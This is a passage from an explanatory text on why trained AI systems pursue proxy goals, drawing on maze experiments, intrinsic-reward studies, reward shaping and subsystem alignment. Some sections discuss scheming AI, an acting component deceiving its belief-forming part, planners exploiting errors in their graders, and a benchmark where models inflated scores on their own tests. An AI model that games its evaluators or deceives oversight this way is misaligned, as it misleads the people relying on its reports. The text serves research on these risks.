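The corner-seeking mouse passed because its one bad level hardly affected the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore consider minimax expected regret as the target instead. Regret is the best score possible in a level minus the score the agent gets. An adversary picks levels to maximise the agent's expected regret, and training looks for a policy that keeps this worst case small.

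Theorem 2 states that any policy whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the lowest possible also scores within *ε* of the best on the true goal after the shift, whatever mix of levels the shift brings. A policy that did the best thing in every level would have no regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and any policy within *ε* of that has a worst-case regret of at most *ε*. Its regret after the shift can't be larger than its worst-case regret. The corner-seeking mouse fails this standard because its regret in the telling level is 1, however rare that level is.

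The adversary only has to find levels where the agent does much worse than it could, so nobody has to know what the proxy is. This is a considerable advantage over ordinary debugging, where someone must first suspect a particular proxy, such as the mouse trying to reach corners.

It also matters that the adversary looks for regret rather than low scores. If some levels had their cheese walled off, they would have no regret, since no behaviour could raise the score. An adversary seeking low scores could still keep choosing those levels, and the mouse would learn nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against an adversary that seeks low scores can leave a proxy in place when some levels offer little to gain.

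The guarantee requires the agent to be able to see what sort of level it is in, because otherwise no single policy may be best in every level. The adversary must also be effective, although the guarantee weakens only in proportion to how far it falls short. More importantly, the trainers must be able to produce the levels that would reveal a wrong goal, and give the right reward in them. For example, if a simulator can produce only red doors, the agent will never encounter a blue one in training. And if the trainers' reward is wrong in an unusual case, the adversary will find that case and train the agent to behave wrongly in it.

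### How the theorems fared in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three maze games, with the proportion of telling levels ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then tried the agents in sets of 256 telling levels. For ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, the results were:

| Game | Proxy | Telling levels needed for the agent to learn the true goal |
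|---|---|---|
| Cheese, usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than necessary | About 10% |

Agents need training cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but the number needed varies by at least a factor of ten between simple games, so there is no general figure. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in one level out of 50 was enough.

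For the worst-case approach, the researchers tried two existing methods. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes new levels by randomly making small edits to the stored ones. Both usually trained on a much higher share of telling levels than the original mix contained. In the game with cheese in the corner, when 1% of levels were telling, every version of the two methods produced cheese-seeking mice, and ordinary training did not.

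The weak point was estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible score. In some experiments, a program calculated this score exactly by solving each maze. With exact scores, agents trained with the editing method learned the true goal in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished it from the proxy. The other experiments used the agent's highest score so far on each level as an estimate of the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, that estimate was badly off because the agent rarely did well by chance when there were few chests, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

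The methods also became less reliable as telling levels became rarer, whereas the theorem guarantees the same protection at any frequency. An adversary that replays levels can only replay those it has already encountered. The editing method succeeded even when the original mix contained no telling levels, because it had been supplied with edits, such as moving the cheese, that could turn an ordinary level into a telling one.

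### Goals left over from earlier training

These experiments use one stage of training and one obvious proxy. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked more broadly whether anyone can predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained agents in small mazes to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, using 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 went on to train on a second object.

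In the main set of 108 agents, each training maze contained only one object, so an agent could earn full reward by seeking crosses, red things, or anything that was not a wall.

Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes that each held two objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs. They then gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were thus mostly consistent, even though nothing in training had rewarded a consistent order of preference.

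Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only a little for diamonds. In an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so a rule such as "networks go by shape" would have failed there.

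Earlier goals also persisted through later training, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two objects shared a feature, the earlier training interfered with the later training. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

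Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small mathematical model. Each colour and shape has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. Training on a goal *g* raises its value to a fixed target. The values of other objects *o* change as well, depending on how similar the network treats them as being:

new value of *o* = old value of *o* + (target − old value of *g*) × *k*(*o*, *g*) / *k*(*g*, *g*)

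Here *k* measures similarity, and the researchers estimated it from the agents' choices. The table below applies the formula with their estimates. For simplicity, the target is 1 and every value starts at 0, although their fitted starting point was slightly negative.

| Value of | Trained on red cross only | Trained on red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Cross shape | 0.67 | 0.25 |
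| Diamond shape | −0.04 | 0.42 |
| Red cross | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red diamond | 0.29 | 1.17 |

By the second stage, the red cross already has a value of 0.42, mostly because it is red. Training only has to add the remaining 0.58, so the cross shape gains less value than it would have from a fresh start. The diamond's value doesn't fall very far, since no diamonds appear in this stage. On these figures, the agent would reach the red cross whenever the cross was alone in the maze, as the reward requires, but would prefer the red diamond if it saw both.

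Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the choices of two-stage agents fairly well. Its average error was 0.19 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, compared with 0.38 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.26 for a version that left out everything before the last stage. A version given both goals but not their order had an error of 0.20, so the order had only a small effect overall.

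These results come from one type of network, one training method and simple mazes, with a single run for each training history. We can infer little about other kinds of system from the preference for crosses. A second round of training can produce perfect behaviour on its own task and still leave the old goal in place. That finding is more significant because companies also train language models in several stages, and some later stages are meant to correct the effects of earlier ones.

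### Counting the goals that fit

Hubinger and colleagues think training is likely to produce a wrong objective. They argue that if the training data cannot distinguish between a large set of objectives, only one of which is the outer objective, most inner optimisers that score well will have a different one. This is a counting argument. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general form, which is that there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Its example is the claim that an extremely capable AI could have any of a vast range of goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival.

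Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this way of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly target a version that Joe Carlsmith discussed in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its trainers' goals while secretly pursuing others. They object that the number of possible goals is not evidence of which one training will find. Treating every goal as equally likely assumes something about training, and they see no reason to assume it.

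They support this with a parallel from ordinary machine learning. Suppose a network learns to answer yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs, and half of them are in its training data. There are 2⁵¹² ways to answer the other half, and only one gets everything right. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network should do no better on new inputs than a coin toss. In practice, networks often do well on new inputs when there is a pattern to learn, because training heavily favours some solutions over others.

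One reply is that researchers spent decades finding methods that generalise well, so the success of those methods is no reason to expect the right goal from methods that nobody designed to produce it. This is fair, but it accepts that the outcome depends on the training method and not on how many goals fit the data. Suppose training is twenty times as likely to give an agent the goal "move right" as the goal "get the coin", and both earn full marks. Selecting on scores doesn't change that ratio, so about 95% of the agents with one of these two goals will move right. Adding a million more goals that fit the data makes almost no difference if training almost never produces them.

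Simplicity is a better reason to expect proxies. Hubinger and colleagues note that many wrong objectives agree with the outer one in training, so there is a good chance that at least some of them are simpler than any right one. A taste for food is easy to build into an animal that can see and smell food. To care directly about spreading its genes, the animal would need an inborn idea of what genes are, since nothing it sees or hears would teach it. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback, and a proxy can also save an agent some computation. Although this argument refers to the number of wrong objectives, it holds if there is just one simple proxy that training finds easily.

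The experiments favour Belrose and Pope on the method of argument. When the coin's position was random in 2% of training levels, the agents mostly learned to get the coin, even though countless wrong goals also fitted the training data, such as getting the coin in those particular levels and moving right everywhere else. "Get the coin" was now one of the simplest goals that fitted. Brown and Young's agents did not behave like random draws from a space of goals either, since a model with 57 fitted numbers could predict much of what they preferred.

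But the same experiments do not support the hope that training will favour the goals the trainers want. When the coin was always at the right, the agents could have learned "get the coin", which was simple and correct, but they learned to go right instead. Belrose and Pope have a good answer to the claim that a wrong goal is likely just because there are so many wrong goals, but that answer gives no reason to expect the right goal where a convenient proxy fits equally well.

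A trainer who can produce cases where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour can make the agent more likely to learn the intended goal, and may need only a few such cases. In a situation that training could not include, the goal the agent pursues will depend on which of the goals consistent with its training results was easiest to learn, and the trainer can't discover that from the agent's scores.

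## Why a limited optimiser often works better with a proxy

A beginner at chess who thinks only about checkmate has little to guide him for most of the game, because checkmate is usually many more moves away than he can calculate. If a teacher tells him that a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five, he will lose fewer pieces and win more games. Capturing pieces is a proxy for winning, and it sometimes misleads, as when the winning move is a sacrifice. The beginner still plays better with the proxy, though a player who could calculate every line to the end would not need it.

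Training may therefore produce proxies for two reasons. The outer optimiser may be unable to tell a proxy from the real goal, as in the maze where every door was red. Or an inner optimiser may get better results with a proxy than with the real goal, in which case selecting on results favours the proxy.

### Hunger and pain instead of genes

Natural selection favours organisms that pass on more copies of their genes, but people mostly care about other things, such as food, company, sex and avoiding pain. Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons why an outer optimiser might produce an inner optimiser that similarly pursues proxies instead of the outer objective.

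One reason is that a proxy saves the inner optimiser work. A person who cared only about spreading his genes would have to work out that eating, cooperating with others and avoiding injury all help him to do so. A child with the same goal would have no reason to avoid stubbing her toe until she realised that the injury might slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans had neither the information nor, perhaps, the brainpower for such reasoning, and any mistake in it could have been fatal. Pain gives people a reason to avoid injury without this reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation, because the outer optimiser has in effect already worked out what tends to help, so the inner optimiser can concentrate on how to get it.

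Pre-computation works only if the link between the proxy and the goal is fairly stable. The link need not be perfect, since better planning can make up for some loss of accuracy. Pre-computation saves more effort in complicated environments, where the consequences of an action are harder to work out. These environments also contain more possible proxies. Pressure to answer quickly discourages search, but if a network searches anyway, the same pressure favours a proxy that is quick to evaluate.

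Proxies are also simpler to describe. A genome can specify a taste for food or an aversion to pain far more briefly than an inborn idea of genes. This advantage is smaller when the learner's observations contain plenty of information about the goal, because the learner can then form its own idea of the goal.

The last reason is the order in which abilities develop. Because gradient descent improves a network in small steps, each new ability has to be useful alongside those the network already has. Suppose a network must learn which actions lead to food and how food leads to offspring. Finding food is useful straight away, but knowing that food leads to offspring only helps once the network can find food. Training will therefore probably teach the network to pursue food first and to connect food with offspring later, if at all. This informal argument from Hubinger and colleagues is only about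 why networks would start with proxies. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their old preferences through a second round of training, which suggests that networks may also keep their proxies.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why evolution did not give people a utility function (a measure of how much they want each outcome) that depends on offspring alone. They answer that useful information comes from two sources. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, but only the individual knows where the food is today. An inborn desire for food combines the two, because it sets the goal and lets the individual decide where to look.

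### Choosing the best inner reward

These arguments suggest that a proxy can help, but not by how much. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made it possible to measure the benefit by treating the choice of an inner reward as an optimisation problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out the framework more fully. The outer optimiser chooses the reward function *r* that maximises

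E[*F*(*h*)]

where:

- *r* is the inner reward, which the agent tries to maximise throughout its life.
- *h* is the history of one life, meaning everything the agent observes and does while it learns from *r* in an environment drawn at random from some range.
- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, such as the total amount of food eaten.
- E is the average over environments and lives.

The framework contains two searches, one inside the other. The outer search compares rewards by the fitness, *F*, that they lead to, and the agent searches for behaviour that earns a lot of whichever reward it has. The agent never uses *F* directly. One candidate reward copies fitness, for example by giving a point for each meal, so by definition the best candidate cannot do worse than that one. The experiments test whether another reward does substantially better.

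In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. One worm is always at the far end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird knows where it is and whether it is hungry, but it can't see a worm unless they are on the same square. It learns from experience what its actions lead to and plans ahead without limit, but it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant. It would do better if it remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal.

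Singh and colleagues considered inner rewards of the form

reward = *a* × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. Repeating an action immediately gives *c* = 1 and earns nothing for novelty, while waiting ten steps earns 0.9 × *b*. The researchers searched for the values of *a* and *b* that led to the most worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps, and averaged the results over 200 simulated environments.

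| Inner reward | Weight on eating (*a*) | Weight on novelty (*b*) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about eating got stuck because its faulty model led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it did not explore the other corridors. The bird with the best reward valued novelty far more than worms. It earned 0.89 for an action it had last taken ten steps earlier on the same square, about six times as much as for a meal. It ate over 370 times as many worms as the bird that cared only about eating.

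That ratio exaggerates the benefit, because the bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than one moving at random. The bird with the best reward still ate nearly seven times as many worms as the random one. The researchers chose the novelty term themselves because they expected it to help, so their search found only how much weight to give it.

Another of their experiments produced something like play. An agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, both boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one penalised a hungry agent less for opening a box than for doing nothing useful. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and was ready when food appeared. Some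 other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time, but then it did not stop often enough to eat.

Real animals show similar motives. Singh and colleagues cite Harlow's 1950 finding that monkeys would spend hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward for solving them. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Children also explore very soon after birth, before repeated experience could have taught them that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that such motives differ from hunger only in degree. Sex is more closely connected with reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict that success.

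### How the benefit depends on the agent's limits

If proxies help because an agent is limited, the benefit should disappear as the limits do. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in the same three corridors. This time the bird could always see the worm, but it could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm from the worst starting position required planning eight steps ahead.

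The researchers found the best combination of rewards for eating and novelty separately for each planning depth. A bird that did not plan acted at random, so its reward made no difference. At depths of eight or more, rewarding only eating produced the best possible behaviour. At depths in between, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, and in some cases it was worth at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. With this reward, a bird that could not plan far enough ahead to reach the worm kept moving to new places until the worm came within its planning range.

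Sorg and colleagues also compared the bird that could not see distant worms with one that kept track of which corridors it had checked. Over much longer runs, the first bird ate 0.0745 worms per step with the best inner reward, while the bird that kept track ate 0.1153. The proxy was therefore a good but incomplete substitute for memory, achieving about 65% of the intake of the bird that kept track.

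Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits gains nothing from having a goal different from its designer's. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make the stronger claim that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants by wanting only descendants than by also wanting food and sex for their own sake. People lack that understanding, so wanting food and sex directly has evolutionary value.

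A limited system may therefore produce worse results when given exactly the intended goal than when given a well-chosen proxy. This does not show that any convenient proxy will do, because the outer search in these experiments tested each candidate by counting the worms and adopted a proxy only if it led to more of what the researchers wanted.

### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

Designers can sometimes guide a learner without changing what it ultimately pursues, usually through reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress to the reward for the final result. Careless shaping, however, can replace the goal. Klassen's (2016) seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle that its programmers rewarded for riding towards a target but did not penalise for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres,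 collecting the reward on each lap.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at the end. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the programmers add 3 points for each move towards the goal. The bicycle can now gain a net 2 points by moving forward, lose 1 by moving back, and repeat. Each round trip earns 1 point, so with unlimited time the bicycle can score more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

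The remedy is to charge 3 points for each move back. A round trip now earns 2 and costs 4, for a loss of 2, exactly as it did before the programmers added any bonus. In general, each state *s* gets a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and moving from *s* to *s*′ earns an additional

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. There is no discounting in the bicycle example, so *γ* is 1, and each position has a potential 3 points higher than the one before it.

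Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such a bonus never changes which policies are best. The reason is that the bonuses along any route mostly cancel out:

1. On its first move, the agent loses the potential of its starting state and gains the discounted potential of the next state.
2. On its second move, it loses the potential it has just gained, with the same discount, and gains that of the following state.
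3. The same happens at every later step, so the total bonus depends only on where the agent starts and where it ends up.
4. If every route ends at the same goal, or discounting shrinks the final term to nothing, the total is the same whatever the agent does. Adding the same amount to every policy's score does not change their order.

Ng and colleagues also showed that only bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged in every environment, a result that *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) later strengthened. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check.

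The ideal potential for a state would be the highest total reward obtainable from it. Learning would then be easy, since the agent could judge each move by its immediate reward. Designers do not know these totals in advance, so they estimate them. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crossing a grid loses 1 point of reward per step, and its moves go in the intended direction about 80% of the time. It therefore needs roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 steps to finish, and the potential is minus that number.

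This kind of shaping gives the learner a better start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts with suitable estimates of how good each action is. Experience gradually replaces those estimates, so the bonus is safe but can't correct a permanent limitation. The bird that could not see distant worms would still get stuck, because the best plan according to its faulty model was a bad one. It needed a reward that kept it exploring throughout its life, and such a reward changes the best policy.

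Engineers often do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests both approaches on a humanoid robot, reports that most work in robotics uses ordinary shaping. On the robot, shaping with the guarantee sped up learning only slightly, although its results depended much less on the size of the bonuses. A designer who cannot make the agent more capable may have to accept a proxy that changes the agent's goal, and then needs another way to ensure that the proxy still leads to good results.

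### Two levels of learning in larger systems

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that trying thousands of rewards one after another is impractical in a large environment. Researchers have therefore developed methods that improve the inner reward step by step, and others that evolve it.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether organisms could learn if natural selection provided the only feedback. Each simulated organism inherited a small network that rated its situation, and learned during its life to act in ways that raised the rating. The outer level consisted only of survival and reproduction, so an organism whose network rated harmful situations highly would tend to die without offspring. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than those that did only one.

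*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses a similar arrangement to study how different surroundings lead to different rewards, which biologists can hardly observe in living animals. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, learns to maximise it, and eventually dies of hunger or old age. A reward function that leads agents to starve disappears because those agents have few or no offspring, not because a central program scores and selects them.

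Competitive games have a more explicit outer measure. In capture the flag, each team tries to seize the other's flag and bring it home, but the final result gives little information about which of a player's many actions helped. In 2019 Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents for this game with two levels of learning. As *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes, they based the agents' inner rewards on game points and used an evolutionary method to find the best settings for them. The outer level measured winning, while each agent pursued game points weighted in its own way. An agent that weighted one kind of point too heavily could collect many of those points and still lose, and the outer level would then favour other settings.

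In each of these systems, the outer process keeps comparing the proxy with results during the proxy's development. By contrast, when engineers train a neural network, they usually set one reward, and gradient descent shapes whatever inner objective the network acquires. Nobody writes that objective down as a separate set of numbers that an outer search could adjust.

### How far evolution is a guide to training

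That difference is central to a dispute about using human evolution as evidence for how AI will behave. The familiar argument is that natural selection favoured genetic fitness but produced people who use contraception, so training an AI on one objective may produce a system that pursues another. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to withstand close examination.

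Quintin Pope and others object that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. Evolution could affect a brain only through the genome, which sets out how the brain grows and what it finds rewarding. Most of what people know, and much of what they want, comes from learning after birth. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network itself in response to what the network has just done. On this view, training is more like learning within one lifetime, with the brain's reward system as the training signal. People's indifference to their genetic fitness would then be no more surprising than an AI's indifference to a goal that its training never rewarded.

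The objection seriously weakens the argument from short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that evolution had to fit its specification of the brain into a limited amount of DNA, and that machine learning seems to differ. A language model's training text also includes a great deal about what people want, so the model could refer to the intended goal using concepts it has already learned, which would add little to the length of the description. Evolution also had much less opportunity to correct mistakes. If a network pursues the wrong goal during training, gradient descent can change the weights responsible without waiting a generation.

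The argument from pre-computation does not depend on evolution, because it concerns how much work the inner optimiser would have to do, not how the proxy got there. In the experiment with the worms, the researchers set the bird's reward directly, without anything like a genome, and the best reward still differed greatly from the number of worms eaten. The argument about the order of development does not depend on evolution either, because it concerns step-by-step methods such as gradient descent. There is also evidence that proxies occur without evolution. In CoinRun, gradient descent acted directly on the network's weights, and the agent still learned to go right instead of getting the coin.

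Direct access to the weights helps only if training includes a situation where the wrong objective causes the wrong behaviour, and the original CoinRun training levels had none. Human evolution shows that selection by results can produce a capable optimiser with different goals, but it is poor evidence for how often training will do this or how much the goals will differ. Experiments on trained networks provide better evidence on both questions.

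### When the conditions change

A proxy that is useful because it takes little computation and works under particular conditions may stop being useful when those conditions change. For most of human history, a desire for sex usually led to children. Reliable contraception weakened that link within a few generations, much too quickly for natural selection to change what people want in response.

A well-chosen proxy can still work after some changes to the environment. Sorg and colleagues put a bird in a world with a dark room, where it could not tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side. The best inner reward added a penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions were often wrong, which led the bird to walk around the room. In a second world, where a large fan pushed the bird away from the worm, the same reward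 led it to eat 0.0782 worms per step. That was almost as many as the 0.0806 it ate with a reward tuned for that world, and far more than the 0.0335 it ate when rewarded only for eating.

Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary test. In both worlds, the bird could reach its food without entering the place it found hard to predict. If all the worms were inside the dark room, the same penalty would discourage the bird from going to them.

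A proxy can also become harmful when the bird's own abilities improve. A reward for novelty helps a bird that can plan only a few steps ahead. If its designers extend its planning to eight steps, rewarding only eating would be enough, but the novelty reward would still encourage detours into empty corridors. Designers should therefore recheck a system's proxies whenever they make it more capable, even if its environment hasn't changed.

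Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to do some of this automatically, by adjusting an agent's inner reward during its lifetime to better serve the designer's goal. This requires the designer's own measure, which in the bird example is the number of worms eaten, to remain available while the agent is in use. The bird's inner reward cannot replace that measure, because a bird that avoids the dark room and starves may still score well on avoiding places it cannot predict.

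## How proxies enter systems that people design

The bird's taste for novelty came from a search over possible rewards. A proxy can also enter a system without any learning or selection, when someone divides a large job into smaller ones. For example, a builder asks a joiner for a staircase and leaves the rest of the house to others. A good staircase usually improves the house, but not if it leaves no room for the kitchen.

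Demski and Garrabrant use "subsystem alignment" to mean keeping a system's parts from working against the whole or each other. They give three reasons designers end up with such conflicts. Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to complete it, designers cannot give every part the full goal, and some parts have to come from a search whose results nobody planned.

### Subgoals and pointers

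Suppose the house-building agent scores its stair-builder's designs by how gentle the climb is. Gentler stairs are longer, so the highest-scoring design runs through the kitchen. The designer can also require the stairs to fit a certain space and leave enough money for the roof, but each requirement gives the stair-builder more of the house to plan.

The designer could instead refer to the main goal without spelling it out, by asking for whatever stairs the main system would want. Demski and Garrabrant call this indirect reference a pointer. But the main system has to judge the result, usually from a report or an estimate. If the house-builder checks the stairs only by photograph, painted cardboard stairs score as well as oak ones and cost less. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a designer can request the job itself, rather than a convincing impression of it, without handing over the entire goal.

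Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this argument in a comment on its forum version, *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018). He thought it assumed that sub-agents pursue their goals over the long term. When he writes a blog post, he aims to write a good post and rarely thinks about his larger goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word or shorten every sentence as much as possible. A subgoal can come with limited time, a limited range of actions or a restriction to normal methods.

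This is a sensible way to get stairs built, and it is how most people delegate. But the subgoal is as narrow as before. An outer constraint protects the kitchen by limiting the sub-agent's time or actions.

### When one part becomes stronger than another

Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent made of two parts. One part forms beliefs and aims only to make them accurate. The other acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing, so it can raise its score either by improving the world or by giving the first part a falsely favourable picture of it. As long as the first part is good at spotting false evidence, improving the world is the better option. If the acting part becomes much more capable, deceiving the first part may become easier.

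A sales director whose bonus depends on the auditors' figures is in a similar position. Two auditors may be enough for a small sales team with simple contracts. If the team grows and its contracts get more complicated, the same two auditors may miss a lot, even though nobody has changed their instructions or the director's.

The design lacks what Demski and Garrabrant call robustness to relative scale, because it works only while the two parts have similar abilities. They distinguish this from robustness to scaling up, which means a system still behaves well when it gets better at optimising, and robustness to scaling down, which means it fails safely when less capable than planned. For example, a system might be safe if it learned human values very precisely but dangerous if it learned them only roughly.

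Relative scale already causes problems in machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If either becomes too strong relative to the other, the training signal disappears and training can fail.

The part that forms beliefs could also become too strong. In a reply under the forum post, Garrabrant described one that makes its predictions come true by removing everything surprising from the world. He thought this unrealistic, and he and Demski say it is also unrealistic to treat the two parts as separate agents. Shah thought the bigger flaw in the example was that the belief-forming part cannot observe what the agent does. If it could, it would much more easily detect that the agent had put a painted screen in front of its own camera. This would improve the design, but only against tricks that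 the belief-forming part could understand.

### Planners and the errors in their estimates

A similar failure can occur without any part trying to deceive another. Suppose engineers write a planner by hand and connect it to a learned world model, a network that predicts what actions will lead to, or a learned value estimate, a network that predicts how well things will turn out. The code may be flawless and still produce bad plans, in four steps:

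1. The network learns from past experience, so its estimates tend to be accurate for familiar plans and less accurate for unusual ones.
2. The planner generates many plans and gets an estimate for each.
3. It chooses the plan with the highest estimate. A plan may come top because it is good or because the network overrates it.
4. The system carries out the plan, and on average the result is worse than the estimate.

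This happens even if the network overrates plans no more often than it underrates them, because the planner discards the underrated ones.

Suppose the network correctly values 999 plans in every 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 10. The remaining plan is worthless, but the network gives it 20. If these errors occur at random, the chance that the planner chooses a worthless plan depends on how many it compares:

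| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a worthless plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The network is 99.9% accurate in every row. Some extra search is useful because the best of 100 sound plans is usually better than the best of ten, but beyond a certain point more search mainly finds the network's mistakes. Training the network on the results of failed plans corrects those mistakes, although the next search may find others. The same effect occurs when a language model is trained to score higher on a learned reward model.

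In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked language models to build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. Each model wrote its own test of its agent, revised the agent, and kept a new version only if it scored higher on that test. The researchers then scored the versions on separate tests that the model had not seen. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own test and 3.2 points on the unseen tests. In 6 of the 24 revisions, the score on the model's own test rose while the score on the unseen tests did not change.

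The estimate in this case was a set of test questions, typically seven or eight, rather than a learned world model. The gap between the two gains also partly reflects how easy the questions were. Of all the builds in which models wrote their own tests, 65% reached a nearly perfect score on them. But when both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11, so selecting by the builder's test still produced some real improvement, though the apparent improvement was much larger.

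Alex Turner thinks designers should not build agents that aim for high evaluations. He discusses a design for making diamonds in which an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts how many diamonds each will produce. If the actor aims for the highest possible prediction, its goal is the prediction and not the diamonds, so a plan that makes the grader mistakenly predict a billion diamonds fully achieves that goal. Improving the grader makes such plans harder to find, but the actor still has reason to look for them.

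Turner contrasts this with a child who values hard work. The child makes plans that involve working hard, and would rate those plans highly if asked, but he isn't looking for the plan he would rate highest. An agent that cared about diamonds in this way could also foresee that searching every possible plan would turn up one that fooled its own judgement, so it would have a reason to avoid that kind of search.

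Critics of the argument point out that a designer who does without a grader has to get the agent to value diamonds, and training may make it value something else. The CoinRun experiment, in which the agent learned to go right instead of getting the coin, shows that this is a serious problem. Turner is right that an actor devoted to a grader's output will exploit the grader's errors if it can find them, but which design is safer depends on how reliably training can instil a chosen value.

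### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer, called the principal, and a worker, called the agent, who divides his effort among several tasks. Their model uses these quantities:

- *t* is the list of efforts, one for each task.
- *B*(*t*) is the benefit to the employer.
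- *C*(*t*) is the personal cost to the worker.
- *x* is measured performance, which includes a random error with variance *σ*².
- *αx* + *β* is the wage, so *α* is the strength of the bonus and *β* is fixed pay.
- *r* is the worker's dislike of risk.

The worker chooses the efforts that give him the highest expected pay minus personal cost. The best bonus is the one that, given his choice, maximises the total gain to both sides:

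*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

The last term is the cost of making the worker's income uncertain. Fixed pay does not appear because it only divides the gain between the two.

To see how the model works, suppose a part-time worker spends *m* hours a week on output, which the employer can measure perfectly, and *u* hours on quality, which the employer cannot measure at all. Perfect measurement makes the risk term zero. The benefit in pounds is 30 × √(*mu*), so output without quality is worth nothing. The worker's cost is

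*C* = ½*m*² + ½*u*² + ½*mu* − 12*m* − 12*u* + 96

With no bonus, the worker is happiest working eight hours on each. A bonus for each hour of output has the following effects:

| Bonus per hour of output | Hours on output | Hours on quality | Benefit to employer | Cost to worker | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 8 | 8 | £240 | £0 | £240 |
| £3 | 12 | 6 | £255 | £6 | £249 |
| £6 | 16 | 4 | £240 | £24 | £216 |
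| £9 | 20 | 2 | £190 | £54 | £136 |
| £12 | 24 | 0 | £0 | £96 | −£96 |

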